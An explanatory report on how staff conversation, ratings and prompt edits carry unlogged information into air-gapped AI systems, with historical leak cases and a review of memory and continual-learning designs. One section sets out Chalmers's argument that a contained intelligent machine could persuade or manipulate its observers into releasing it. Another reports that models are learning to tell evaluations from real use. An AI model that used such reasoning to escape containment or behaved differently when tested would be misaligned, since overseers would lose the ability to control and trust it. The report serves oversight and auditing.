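# Staff Conversation as an Unrecorded Input to Isolated AI Systems

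## What an isolated AI system is and how staff talk reaches it

An isolated AI system runs on machines with no connection, or only a tightly filtered one, to outside networks. Intelligence agencies, armed forces and infrastructure companies use such systems to keep sensitive data on their own premises. In May 2024, Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 onto a cloud with no link to the internet, for US intelligence agencies. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported a Microsoft executive as saying that no major large language model (a program that writes text by predicting which words come next) had run fully separated from the internet before. By October 2026 the practice was ordinary enough for a software developers' conference, where Gheorghe-Roman (2026), in *AI in the Dark*, described putting an AI service into production in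 a defence environment with no internet access and no cloud services.

Staff still talk to these systems. They ask questions, correct answers, explain what has changed since yesterday, and sometimes just chat. Whatever they say is outside information that reaches the system without a network link.

The usual name for this separation is an air gap. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, sets two conditions: the systems on either side have no physical connection, and data passes between them "only manually, under human control". Shirey's example is a person who carries a disk across a room from one computer to another. Read literally, the definition also covers an operator who hears some news in the corridor and types it into the isolated system. ("Operator" here means a member of staff who runs, maintains or uses the system; AI companies often use the word for a business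 that deploys their product.) Talk is therefore one of the normal ways for data to cross an air gap, rather than a breach of it. However, a security office can't register, scan or lock away a remark as it can a disk.

Definitions of isolation that focus on hardware tend to overlook conversation. In 2022 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and the issuers of website security certificates agree on common rules, debated what "air gapped" should mean. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes one draft, under which data can cross only with human intervention and a transfer device, but talk needs no device. The entry for *logical perimeter* in the online glossary of NIST, the US government's standards institute, comes closer. It draws a system's boundary around all intended users who receive its output without a reliable human review, and calls the place where that review happens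 an "air gap". The entry concerns output, but it counts people as part of the system, and input should be treated the same way because operators spend eight hours a day inside the boundary and the rest outside it.

Informal conversation is talk with the system that is not part of an approved task or data transfer, such as greetings, asides, jokes, complaints and opinions. An unlogged channel is a route by which information reaches the system without leaving a record that someone else can later inspect. Informal conversation often travels by an unlogged channel, but not always. A joke is logged if the software stores every message with a name and a time, and an auditor can read the store. An official instruction may also go unlogged if staff can wipe their chat history.

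### A remark on the night shift

In an invented example, a water company runs a sealed AI system that plans maintenance at a treatment works. One night, an operator asks it for next week's pump schedule. In the same message, the operator mentions that the safety office has moved Thursday's inspection to the following Monday, and complains that the rule requiring two signatures for every valve change wastes half the night.

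The first remark is a factual claim that can be checked against the safety office's calendar, and a good schedule depends on it. The second expresses a value, the operator's view of what is worth the trouble, so it can't be checked in the same way. It also implies two facts: there is a two-signature rule, and at least one member of the night staff resents it. If the system then stops reminding people about the second signature, it is treating a complaint as a working rule, although nobody with the authority to change the original rule has done so.

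The company's network monitor records neither remark, because it inspects only traffic that crosses the boundary between the sealed machines and everything else, and the remarks never crossed it. The operator had arrived some hours earlier already knowing about the inspection, perhaps from a supervisor's phone call, and then typed the remarks at an approved terminal, under a valid account, in the intended program. A second monitor on the internal network would not help much. It might record that a message went from terminal to server, but a request for a schedule produces the same kind of message. Even a filter that reads the text would probably look for malicious code or secrecy markings, and an ordinary sentence about Monday contains neither.

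### Where the words go

What happens to the two remarks depends on which part of the system they end up in. The explanations below come from documentation for Claude, a connected commercial product made by Anthropic, but the same distinctions apply to language models on sealed machines.

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. As a by-product, they come to store knowledge of the world, which Anthropic calls parametric memory ("parameters" is another word for weights). The weights of the water company's system may hold a great deal about pumps in general but nothing about Monday's inspection, because the safety office made that decision long after training ended.

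The remark goes first into the context window, which is all the text the model can refer back to while it writes, including its own replies. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* compares it to a working memory, distinct from the training data. While the operator's message is in the window, it can affect every answer in that conversation. The schedule will probably leave Monday free, but the complaint is also in the window, since the model doesn't store passing remarks separately. The window is finite, and some chat programs drop the oldest text as new text arrives, so in a long conversation the remark may be gone before the shift ends.

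Persistent memory is what the software around the model saves in one session and supplies in later ones. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a version in which the model can create, read, update and delete files in a directory, and the files remain after the conversation ends. They can hold instructions as well as facts. A sample file in Anthropic's documentation contains customer service guidelines, such as always addressing customers by their first name. In the water company's case, a file might contain the line "inspection moved to Monday", and below it "staff find the two-signature rule unnecessary". When the day shift opens a new conversation, the model reads the file, and the night operator's opinion becomes part of the background to the day shift's work, perhaps without their knowledge.

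So the same sentence can last for minutes, or until someone deletes a file. It can last even longer in a continually learning system, which updates its weights or stored memory from its own use, while a static model's weights stay fixed no matter how much people say to it.

### Leaks outward and leaks inward

Computer scientists studied how to seal off a program long before language models existed, and they were concerned with what might get out. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else owns and doesn't want the owner to get the data. Lampson lists several ways the program could leak it. The program could keep the data in memory until its owner next called it, write the data to a file, send a message, or encode a few bits in the bill. It could also vary the load it put on the computer, so that another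 program could time the slowdowns and decode them. Lampson calls this last kind of channel a covert channel, meaning one that was not intended to carry information at all.

Lampson was writing about shared computers of the early 1970s, which had neither AI nor an air gap, but some of the reasoning still applies. Lampson's starting rule is that a confined program "must be memoryless", unable to keep anything from one call to the next. The rule is meant to stop outward leaks, but it also prevents a program from accumulating what its users tell it, so persistent memory weakens isolation in both directions. Lampson also observes that a leak usually leaves the victim with no sign of it, while a program that does its job badly leaves bad output as evidence. The effect of the night-shift remark is similarly hard to detect, because a schedule with Monday kept free looks like any other.

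The argument about information leaking into an isolated system comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In 2010 he published an analysis of the singularity, the runaway growth in intelligence that might follow if each generation of machines designed a cleverer one. He wanted people to be able to study such machines before trusting them. The obvious proposal is to build them inside a simulated world, run on a computer, from which nothing can escape.

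Chalmers then argues that a perfect seal of this kind is impossible, or at least pointless, because a simulation that affects no one is useless. Its makers must at least observe it, which lets information out. If the machines can also talk to their makers, they can offer reasons for opening the seal, such as cures for diseases that are killing people now. Even without conversation, a sufficiently intelligent machine that had read human texts could work out how its observers think and behave in whatever way would lead them to release it. Chalmers concludes that containing the machines also requires keeping information from them. People must not talk to them or give them material about human beings, and the simulated world must have as few peculiarities as possible, because peculiarities are clues about its designers.

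Observation weakens isolation in a second way, which matters more for everyday systems. When observers respond to what they see by rerunning a test, rewording a question or restarting the machine, each choice gives the system a little information about them. They reveal much more when they talk to the system. For example, an operator who is only checking the output but answers a surprising result with "that can't be right, they only serviced that pump in March" has told the system what they expected, when the pump was serviced and that they have some confidence in the maintenance crew.

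Only a modest part of Chalmers's argument applies to an ordinary sealed system, such as a water company's. A specification that covers only what may come out is incomplete, because the people who watch the output are also a source of input. The argument is a thought experiment, and its worst outcomes depend on a machine far more intelligent than people. Today's language models fail the no-information condition before anyone switches them on, because they are trained on human writing. Chalmers calls a perfect seal unattainable but still recommends an approximate one for early systems.

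### Why anyone wants to control the input

Organisations that run these systems today have more mundane reasons to care, including secrecy between users. Staff who share a system do not all have permission to know the same things, and anything the system absorbs from one of them might surface in an answer to another. Microsoft designed its 2024 system with this in mind. William Chappell, the executive in charge, told Manson that the model was static, able to read files but not to learn from them, because the government would not want it to learn from people's questions and then somehow reveal them. About 10,000 people could in theory have had access. GZERO Media, a news outlet, likewise described a model that does not learn from what people type and does not spread secrets between users. Evidence from a real isolated AI system is rare, but these accounts show only what the designers feared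 and intended. The agencies had not yet tested or accredited the service when Chappell spoke.

An evaluation is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research institute's summary of the international expert report of that name, lists among its critical findings that models are learning to distinguish evaluations from real use. That finding concerns AI models in general, not isolated ones, but staff talk could make the problem worse. A tester who types "last run of the evaluation" tells the model that it is being tested. In July 2026, after an incident with OpenAI's models, cybersecurity experts who spoke to Alspach (2026) for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* called for air-gapped testing of the most capable models. An air gap would cut the network link, but it would not stop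 testers from giving such cues.

Staff talk can also make a system less predictable. The software developer Simon Willison compared the memory features of two connected chatbots and preferred the one that showed when it was consulting past conversations, because he wants to know what enters the context so that he can anticipate its effect on the model. An organisation that approves a sealed system after months of checks has even more reason to want to know this. If the memory files then fill up with six months of opinions from night-shift staff, the system in use is no longer quite the same as the one the organisation approved.

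Silence is still not a sensible goal, because most of these systems exist to talk with staff. A maintenance planner that nobody may tell about a moved inspection will plan for the wrong day. Suppliers now sell the ability to take in local knowledge as an advantage. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes a 2026 project with the data company Palantir to put NVIDIA's models into air-gapped government systems. It promises that agencies can keep improving the models on site with new data and feedback, and will own weights that "encode their operational knowledge". Anthropic makes a similar case for memory in its connected products, where notes kept from earlier sessions are meant to make later work more accurate. Both companies have a commercial interest, and neither claims that stray remarks improve anything. But the case against total silence is hard to dispute, and the two founding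 texts support it. Chalmers found the perfectly sealed system pointless. Lampson thought total isolation "quite impractical" and proposed limiting how much a covert channel could carry where closing it would cost too much.

The objection is a reason to allow staff input, but not to leave it unrecorded. The night operator should be able to say that the inspection has moved, and even to complain about the signatures. But the water company needs to be able to find out afterwards who said it, when, and whether the system kept it.

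## Listing the ways people carry information across an air gap

To find out who told its maintenance planner about Monday's inspection, the water company first needs to know every place where people can give the planner information. It probably already has a diagram of the cables, but it also needs a list of everyone who works on or near the system, on every shift, including the supplier's engineers who visit twice a year. For each person, someone records what words, files or judgements that person could put into the system in a normal week, and where each would go in.

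For a system built around a language model, eight routes cover most of what people can do.

| Route | Who uses it | Direction | Record it usually leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed chat | Operators on every shift, testers | Both ways | Full text with account and time, if the software keeps it and staff can't wipe it |
| Speech near a microphone | Anyone in the room, including visitors | Inward; outward too if the system talks | At best a transcript, often without the speakers' names |
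| Maintenance console | Administrators, the supplier's engineers | Both ways | A list of commands, sometimes under a shared account |
| Pasted text | Operators, testers | Inward | The text, under the name of whoever pasted it |
| Uploaded files | Operators, analysts, engineers | Inward | File name and time; a copy only if the system keeps one |
| Ratings and corrections | Operators, reviewers | Inward | A score or a changed answer, seldom a reason |
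| Edits to prompts | Administrators, developers | Inward, reaching every user | A history of versions, or only the latest text |
| Removable media | Administrators, contractors | Both ways | An entry in a register and a scan result, if the carrier stopped at the desk |

Pasted text is easy to underrate because it goes into the same box as typed chat, and a log may not distinguish the two. If the night operator pastes in a paragraph from a supervisor's handover note, the log will show the supervisor's words as the operator's. The log then contains all the text but has the wrong provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, who supplied it and what was done to it.

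Operators can convey a preference through ratings alone. An operator who clicks thumbs-down every time the planner mentions the second signature has complained about the rule as clearly as one who types the complaint, but the record may hold only a row of low scores. Prompt edits have the widest reach because the software places the system prompt in front of every conversation. An administrator who hears the night shift grumbling in a corridor and adds "keep safety reminders short" to the prompt has changed the planner for everybody. An auditor could later find only the new line in the file, and perhaps its date.

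The maintenance console is a window where administrators give commands directly to the machine, bypassing the chat program, so the chat log doesn't include what they type there. The microphone picks up people who never meant to use the system and who may not know that it detects speech.

The table's last column describes what is typical, and an organisation should test it against its own system. Someone from outside the team can pick one recent event on each route, such as a correction from last Tuesday, and try to find out who made it, exactly when, and what it contained. If they can't, the route is unlogged, even if the manual describes a log. The organisation should repeat the test whenever the software changes, because an update can add a microphone button or an upload box.

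Four documented crossings support this approach, though all involve older technology rather than AI systems. In three, people carried malware (software written to do harm) into computers with little or no connection to the internet. In the fourth, military plans leaked from a classified network to private phones. These cases are good evidence of how people get things past a barrier, but they provide no evidence of what an isolated model does with a remark it receives.

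### Buckshot Yankee

In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency noticed a program inside the military's classified networks that was trying to send signals to the outside. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, describes what followed, based on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others who knew the operation. The program, called agent.btz, copied itself onto any thumb drive that someone plugged into an infected computer, and from the drive onto the next computer. It had reached SIPRNet, the network for secret material, and the network for top-secret intelligence. Nakashima describes such networks as typically air-gapped, though Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, says they have "only the thinnest of connections" to the public internet.

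Accounts differ on who carried the worm in. Nakashima's officials thought the most likely carrier was a soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan, where most of the infections occurred, who had used a drive at an internet café and then put it into a classified machine. In *Defending a New Domain*, the Pentagon's official account, Deputy Secretary Lynn (2010) places the event at a base in the Middle East and blames a foreign intelligence agency for the code. In a talk reported by CHDS, a US centre for homeland security training, Lynn added a motive, saying that someone was moving data from the unclassified network to the classified one. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, published a version in which Russian intelligence allegedly planted the worm on drives bound for shops near NATO's headquarters in Kabul. Some of the officers who cleaned up the infection told Shachtman that they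 doubted the spy story altogether. The worm was a variant of one that the security firm Symantec had put in its lowest risk class.

Investigators looking for the source collected thousands of drives and found many of them infected, but they never identified the one that started the infection. None of the published accounts accuses the person at the classified machine of meaning harm.

The military responded in November 2008 by banning thumb drives worldwide, which angered officers in the field who used them to download combat imagery and share after-action reports. The ban lasted until February 2010, when an order allowed some drives again, provided the government had bought and owned them (GCN, 2010). Shachtman puts the clean-up at nearly 14 months. According to an award citation reprinted in a commemorative history of JTF-GNO, the task force that then defended the military's networks, the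 threat had put more than 2.5 million computers at risk and the response spanned 99 countries.

In *Cyber Defense Cost Pentagon $100 Million in Six Months, Officials Say*, Garamone (2009) reported that sum in April 2009 for defending the military's networks against attacks in general. The television station 6abc added that the Pentagon would not say how much of it was spent on outside attacks and how much on problems its own employees had caused by accident. The share spent on agent.btz is therefore unknown.

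General Kevin Chilton, who led the command responsible for the networks, later said he had asked how many computers the military had and how it had configured them. According to Shachtman, he could not get an answer in over a month. Without an inventory, the people in charge could not say how far the infection might have spread, though the missing inventory did not cause it. An organisation that learns of a false fact in its AI system will face the same question about its conversations, ratings and prompt edits, and it will be better placed to answer if it already has a record of them.

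Lynn wrote of a "digital beachhead" from which data could have gone to servers under foreign control, but officials told Nakashima that no evidence had emerged of agent.btz reaching its controllers or delivering secret documents to an enemy. The malware had come in on thumb drives, and with almost no internet connection it had hardly any way to send data out. The inventory has a direction column because the same barrier can be strong in one direction and weak in the other.

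Staff talk is harder to detect than agent.btz. Analysts caught the malware because it repeatedly tried to contact an outside server, and an operator's remark produces no such signal.

### Stuxnet, Conficker and the people who carry drives

Contractors played a larger part in the spread of Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010. According to Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*, it destroyed many centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in an operation that observers believe US and Israeli teams led. The centrifuges' control computers were not on the internet, so the attackers first targeted companies connected with the plant.

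Prince's *Symantec: Stuxnet Targeted 5 Organizations in Iran* (2011) reports that Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran. The attackers hit three of them once, one twice and one three times during 2009 and 2010. SC Magazine's *First Stuxnet victims identified* lists the five by name, as researchers at the security firm Kaspersky later identified them. At least two developed industrial automation systems. Firms like that have ordinary reasons to bring files to a customer's site, and their engineers work with configuration files as part of the job. MITRE's *Replication Through Removable Media* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, notes that the earliest version of Stuxnet depended on somebody opening an infected configuration file from a USB stick.

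It is uncertain who carried the worm into the plant. MITRE allows for a willing insider or a third party such as a contractor, and The Cipher Brief considers it unclear whether the person who brought the drive knew what was on it. Some earlier steps may not have involved a memory stick. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet Patient Zero* examines one infection that happened within hours of the attackers building that copy of the program, which makes a memory stick an unlikely explanation. The worm also spread outward from one of the five organisations, which the attackers had hit three times and which Kaspersky's research site Securelist calls the "patient zero" of the worldwide outbreak in 2010.

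An inventory that covers only the organisation's own staff would have missed all this. The list should include the supplier's engineer and the laptop on which the engineer prepared last month's update. An engineer can also carry information to an AI system by talking to it. One who services sealed systems for several customers picks up facts and habits at each of them and, while testing the water company's AI planner, may mention to it how another waterworks schedules its valves. The remark would be helpful, and probably nobody would think to register it.

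The power-plant case seems to have been unplanned. Staff at the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Germany found malware on a computer with no internet connection. The malware included Conficker, a worm that had spread widely across the internet soon after agent.btz. Staff then found the same malware on 18 removable drives in the plant. According to MITRE, officials suspected that someone had accidentally brought Conficker in on a thumb drive, from home or from another computer on the site. The known consequence was the work of checking more than 1,000 computers for infection and cleaning them up.

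Stuxnet's builders chose their target carefully, while whoever brought Conficker to Gundremmingen was probably just careless, but in both cases a person with permission to be there plugged in a drive. Security specialists use the term "unintentional insider" for someone with authorised access who causes harm, or makes it more likely, without meaning to. The person who carried Stuxnet in may also have been one, since someone can carry a deliberate attack without knowing it. An inventory therefore shouldn't list malicious and accidental routes separately. Intent matters later, when managers decide how to treat the person, but it makes little difference to where the vulnerability is.

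The security company ESET studied 17 sets of malware built for air-gapped systems, including agent.btz, and found that all of them had entered by USB drive. Laboratories have shown that a computer can leak data without human help, for example by blinking a light, but ESET found no real instance of this. Its team leader told Dark Reading that USB drives were the only point of entry "ever observed". In his example, an administrator downloads an installer on a connected computer, copies it to a drive, and carries the drive from one air-gapped machine to the next.

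ESET's study strongly supports the view that people carry things across air gaps, and it strongly supports controlling removable media first. It gives weaker support for stopping there, because a study of malware can only find the routes that malware takes. An organisation that locked every USB port would have dealt with only one of the eight rows in the table.

### The Signal chat of March 2025

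On the evening of 14 March 2025, the general in charge of US Central Command emailed the office of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the details of the next day's air strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. The email was marked secret and not to be shared with foreign nationals. It travelled over SIPRNet, the network that agent.btz had infected 17 years earlier. In December 2025, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) published an account of how the contents left that network.

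On the morning of the 15th, Hegseth was in a temporary secure room at his residence with two aides. His daily packet contained a copy of the email, with the secrecy marking at the top and bottom of each page. At 11:35 he had a call with the general. At 11:44 he used his personal phone to post a message to a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The message listed launch times, strike times, and types of aircraft and weapons. The first strikes came about two hours later. The group's 19 members included the editor of *The Atlantic*, whom the National Security Advisor had added by mistake.

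The public found out because of that mistake. *The Atlantic* published its first article on 24 March and the details of the strikes two days later. The Pentagon's record was much less complete. One member of the group had chosen a setting that deleted messages automatically, and by the time officials took screenshots of Hegseth's phone on 27 March, the strike messages were gone. Hegseth declined to be interviewed or to hand over the phone, and the Pentagon declined to release a fuller transcript that it had received from the White House, so the inspectors relied on the magazine's copy. Federal law requires officials who do business on a private account to forward a complete copy to an official account within 20 days, and the inspectors concluded that neither Hegseth nor his office had done so.

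The inspectors could still show where the message had come from. Its details matched the general's emails, and the phrase "We are currently clean on OPSEC" appeared in both (OPSEC is operations security, the practice of keeping plans from an enemy). The general had also sent an update at 12:55 with slightly different times, and the times in the chat matched only his email from the night before. A distinctive phrase and an out-of-date detail were enough to identify the source. This is encouraging for anyone who has to trace a stray fact in an AI system, but the method needs copies of both texts, and here one of them survived largely because a journalist was in the group by accident.

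In a written statement, Hegseth described the message as an "unclassified summary" of general details and argued that he had the authority to declassify them. The DoD Office of Inspector General accepted that he had that authority but found that he had broken a Pentagon instruction that bans using personal devices for official business and unapproved apps for non-public information. It also found that he had created a risk to pilots and to the mission, although no harm resulted. His spokesman announced a "TOTAL exoneration", but Defense One (2025) rejected that reading. The dispute over classification hardly affects this inventory. Security offices use the word "spillage" when information arrives on a system that is not authorised to hold it, and Signal on a private phone was not authorised to hold non-public military information, classified or not.

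The episode was part of a wider pattern. Officials told the inspectors about other Signal groups that Hegseth had created, and News From The States reported that one official described a second group in which Hegseth had posted the same strike details. A companion report by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) summarises seven earlier reports, from 2021 to 2024, and treats the use of such apps as a problem across the department. In one of those cases, air force staff at a supply centre in Romania had sent official information over public networks from personal devices. The inspectors traced this to the staff's superiors, who had given them neither guidance on what was secret nor approved equipment for the job. Hegseth did have approved equipment, so a lack of equipment explains some crossings but not all of them.

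### Code and meaning

In the earlier cases, drives carried the malware. In the Signal case, one person read a document and restated its contents in a message. The message left out the secrecy markings at the top and bottom of each page, so a filter that searched for them would have let it through. A ban on thumb drives like the one in 2008 would not have stopped it either.

Staff talk to an AI system is mostly of this second kind, with the direction reversed. An operator reads a memo or hears something in a meeting, then walks to the terminal and rephrases it. The system receives a plain statement, usually without whatever showed that the memo was a draft, confidential or already out of date. Hegseth's message is a small example, because some of its times were out of date within an hour and a quarter and nothing in the chat would have shown this.

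The line between code and meaning is also less clear for language models than it was for the computers of 2008. Only a program could change what those computers did, so an ordinary sentence in a document had no effect. A language model follows instructions written in ordinary sentences, and may treat even the night operator's complaint as one. Organisations that already have a good desk for scanning media should keep it, but they shouldn't expect it to catch sentences like these.

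The inventory can at least list, beside each role, the outside sources that the person in it regularly hears or reads before sitting down at the terminal. The list would not record particular remarks, and people will always know things that aren't on it, but an investigator could use it to decide where to start asking. The entry for the night operator at the water company might include only the supervisor's phone calls, the shift's group chat, the safety office's notices, and whatever the pump contractor mentions over coffee.

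## Deciding what the system may keep from a conversation

The water company's inventory shows how the night operator's two remarks entered the system. One was the news that Thursday's inspection has moved to Monday, and the other was a complaint about the two-signature rule. The company still has to decide how long the system may keep each remark and whose work it may affect. The answers depend mostly on where the software puts the words. A system built around a language model may have six places for them.

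| Where the remark goes | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | How to erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Until the conversation ends or the software drops older text | Whoever is using that conversation | Close the conversation |
| Notes the system writes | Until someone edits or deletes the file | Everyone whose sessions load the file | Delete the line, with any copies or summaries of it |
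| Search index | Until someone removes the entry | Anyone whose question matches it and who has permission to see it | Delete the stored text and its index entry |
| Transcripts saved for fine-tuning | Until the retention period ends; after training, as long as the new weights stay in use | Every user of the retrained model | Before training, delete the transcript; afterwards, return to older weights and retrain without it |
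| Ratings that train a reward model | As long as the reward model, or any model trained with it, stays in use | Every user of those models | Delete the rating, then retrain the reward model and the main model |
| Live reinforcement learning | From the next update, as long as those weights or their successors stay in use | Every user of the shared model | Restore weights saved before the remark, and lose everything learned since |

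One message can end up in several of these places at once. Closing a conversation clears the context window, but the transcript may already be in a folder that the developers will later use for training. A general assurance that a system "does not retain conversations" is therefore hard to check, and the company needs a separate answer for each row.

### Text that someone can still delete

The context window is the easiest place to control, provided that people close their conversations. If a control-room terminal stays open from one shift to the next, the day shift may continue in the night operator's conversation, which still contains the operator's complaint.

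Notes last longer. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, studied them in OpenClaw, a connected assistant that keeps files about its user and can operate other programs. They describe the way such a memory changes with a short formula:

S(t+1) = Φ(S(t), o(t), a(t))

Here t counts the interactions, and S(t) is the persistent memory at interaction t, meaning all the files that the assistant will load again later. The assistant observes o(t), such as the operator's message, and responds with a(t), such as writing a schedule. The update rule Φ (phi) takes the old memory, the observation and the response, and produces S(t+1), the memory with which the next interaction begins. The response depends on the memory as well as the message, so a line that enters S tonight can change tomorrow's schedule, which then also goes into Φ.

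An organisation that wants no notes at all needs a Φ that always returns S(t) unchanged. This is Lampson's rule that a confined program must be memoryless. Most organisations will want to keep only some notes, so it matters a good deal who or what applies Φ. In an assistant of this kind, the language model largely decides what is worth writing down. Xu and colleagues worry that the model will mistake a passing request for a permanent default, and they found that ordinary conversation could cause this without an attacker.

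The damage also depends on which file the line goes into. Xu and colleagues give the most weight to three files: the long-term memory, the assistant's core instructions and its defaults for using tools. They give less weight to the files that describe the assistant's identity, its style and its user, and the least to short-term notes. "Staff find the two-signature rule unnecessary" is gossip in the short-term notes but close to an order in the core instructions. A sensible first restriction is to let the system save lines from conversation in the short-term notes, and to allow only a named administrator to change the instruction files.

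A search index works differently, because the model receives stored text only when somebody asks a related question. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, describes the version that companies sell to US defence and intelligence agencies. The software stores documents in a database that sorts them by meaning rather than by keyword. When an analyst who works on Iraq asks how many warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software searches the library that the analyst has clearance to read and passes the relevant text to the language model, which writes the answer. If the analyst asks about China, the search finds nothing, because that library has no documents on China. German adds that the agencies often set such systems to delete questions and answers when a session ends. Much of this account comes from people who sell the systems, though the basic method is standard.

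The method protects secrets because each document keeps its own label, which the software can check before the model sees the text. Chat is harder to protect this way. If the water company indexes old conversations along with its manuals, the night operator's complaint might come up eight months later when a trainee asks how to change a valve, with no label marking it as an opinion or as meant only for the night shift. An index of conversations should therefore start out closed to everyone but the person who had them, and a supervisor can move useful items into the shared library one by one.

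### What training does to a remark

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen texts. If the company saves a year of transcripts and fine-tunes its planner on them, the training program works through them in small batches and changes the weights slightly after each batch. In its simplest form, one step is:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η · (1/n) · Σ ∇ℓ(θ(k), x(j))

θ (theta) stands for all the model's weights, written as one long list of numbers, and k counts the steps. The batch contains n texts, x(j) is the j-th of them, and Σ means adding up the results for all n. The loss, ℓ, measures how badly a model with weights θ(k) predicts the words of x(j): the less probable the model found the words that really came next, the higher the loss. The gradient, ∇ℓ, records for every weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The minus sign moves each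 weight the other way, so that the loss falls. η (eta) is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step.

Suppose the night operator's message is the seventh text in a batch of 16. Its share of the step is −(η/16) · ∇ℓ(θ(k), x(7)), a tiny change that may alter every weight in the model. Someone who had recorded that share could undo it immediately by subtracting it from the weights. One step later, subtracting it no longer works exactly, because the program calculated the next gradients from weights that the message had already altered. After thousands of steps, the operator's contribution is mixed with everyone else's.

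Even after training on the remark, the planner may not retain it. A sentence that occurs once may have almost no effect on the model, while a complaint that 30 operators repeat all year probably has a clear one. An auditor can read a notes file to see what it contains, but has to test a model to find out what it retained from training. A remark is therefore easiest to remove after the software has saved it and before anyone trains on it.

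Ratings affect the weights less directly, through a reward model, which is a second model trained on people's ratings to predict which answers they will like. Developers then use its predictions as the score in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If the night operator clicks thumbs-down whenever the planner mentions the second signature, the reward model may learn to score such reminders badly, and any planner trained with it will tend to leave them out, even on the day shift. If the night shift, which is quieter at a treatment works, rates five times as many answers as the day shift, the reward model will mostly predict the night shift's preferences. Deleting the ratings afterwards doesn't undo their effect on the planner until someone retrains both models.

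### Learning from every reply

Fine-tuning leaves time for someone to read the transcripts before the model learns from them. *OpenClaw-RL: Train Any Agent Simply by Talking* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes most of that time by continually updating a model's weights while people use it.

The system treats each new message from a user as a reaction to the model's last answer. A separate judge model reads the answer and the reaction, and votes several times on whether the answer was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The majority vote becomes the score. If the user asks again, the system counts that as dissatisfaction, so an operator who repeats a question because of a phone call may lower the score of a good answer. The judge also checks whether the reaction contains a usable correction, such as "You should have checked the file first", and turns it into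 a short hint. A reply such as "thanks, looks good" affects only the score.

The training program then adds the hint to the original conversation and compares two sets of probabilities for each word of the answer. For a candidate word v, it calculates:

Δ(v) = log p(v | conversation with hint) − log p(v | conversation alone)

Here p is the probability the same model gives to v in each case. If Δ(v) is positive, the hint makes the word more likely, and the update makes it more likely without the hint too. The program uses only the few words to which the model already gave the highest probability, four in the main experiments. In the tests with personal assistants, it also limited Δ(v) to between −1 and +1, so no single comparison counted for more than a 2.7-fold difference in probability. The score and the hint each produce a loss, and training weights the two losses equally by default.

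After enough updates, the model behaves as if the hint were in its context even when it isn't. This is worse for an auditor than a notes file, which contains a sentence that someone can find and question.

To test the system, Wang and colleagues had a larger language model play three users who brought it school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look as if an AI had written them, without bold type or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The users never mentioned these preferences in the first message of a session. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the model's first answer to satisfy the user's preference three sessions in a row. The average was 10.3 sessions when all three users shared one model, compared with 15.0 when each had a separate model. Mem0 and Cognee, two products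 that store notes instead of changing weights, took 14.5 and 14.9 sessions in the shared setting, and both took 15.1 in the separate one.

In the shared setting, the model picked up the student's wish to hide the use of AI in 11.6 sessions, about as quickly as the teacher's wish for kindness, at 11.4. The method has no step for checking whether a user is entitled to what they want. The night operator's grumbling about signatures would go through the same judge as a correction from the safety manager.

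The users were simulated and had simple tastes in style, and the system was connected and ran a small model, so we can infer little from the figures about how fast a real planner would absorb facts or working rules. Each simulated user also had a different job, so the figures don't show what happens when two operators want opposite things from the same task. But the basic design could run without the internet, since it needs only a server, a model and some terminals, all of which a sealed site has. The system can also trace each message to its session, which would help an investigator, although the weights themselves don't store that information.

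A system can also combine the two kinds of learning. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes MetaClaw, a system that combines a base model with a written library of skills that grows as the system works. An organisation that asks its supplier whether "the system learns" should therefore ask about the weights and the files separately.

### A static model for spies, and a plan to train on secrets

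Microsoft made its 2024 model for US intelligence agencies static so that one user's secrets could not surface in another user's answers. Chappell, the Microsoft executive, told Manson that this would let the government keep the model "clean". The precaution makes sense for questions as well as documents, because a question can be a secret too. An analyst who asks about the same harbour ten times in a week reveals what the agency is interested in, even if no classified document comes up.

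As long as nobody retrains the model, its fixed weights rule out the last three rows of the persistence table but not the first three. Manson's report leaves open whether the software around the model saved the questions, and for how long.

Nearly two years later, in March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that AI models in classified settings still answered questions without learning from the data they processed, and that the Pentagon was discussing a change. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained on classified data inside an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and the company's staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon planned to test how well models performed after training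 on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that Aalok Mehta, who had led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, worried that if the whole department used the same model, people could get information from it that their clearance didn't cover. He was not worried about secrets reaching the public, since the military would have its own versions of the models. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares files for search systems, made the same point to German about access within an agency, saying that with an assistant that holds all of an agency's secrets, "Compartmentalization goes out the window."

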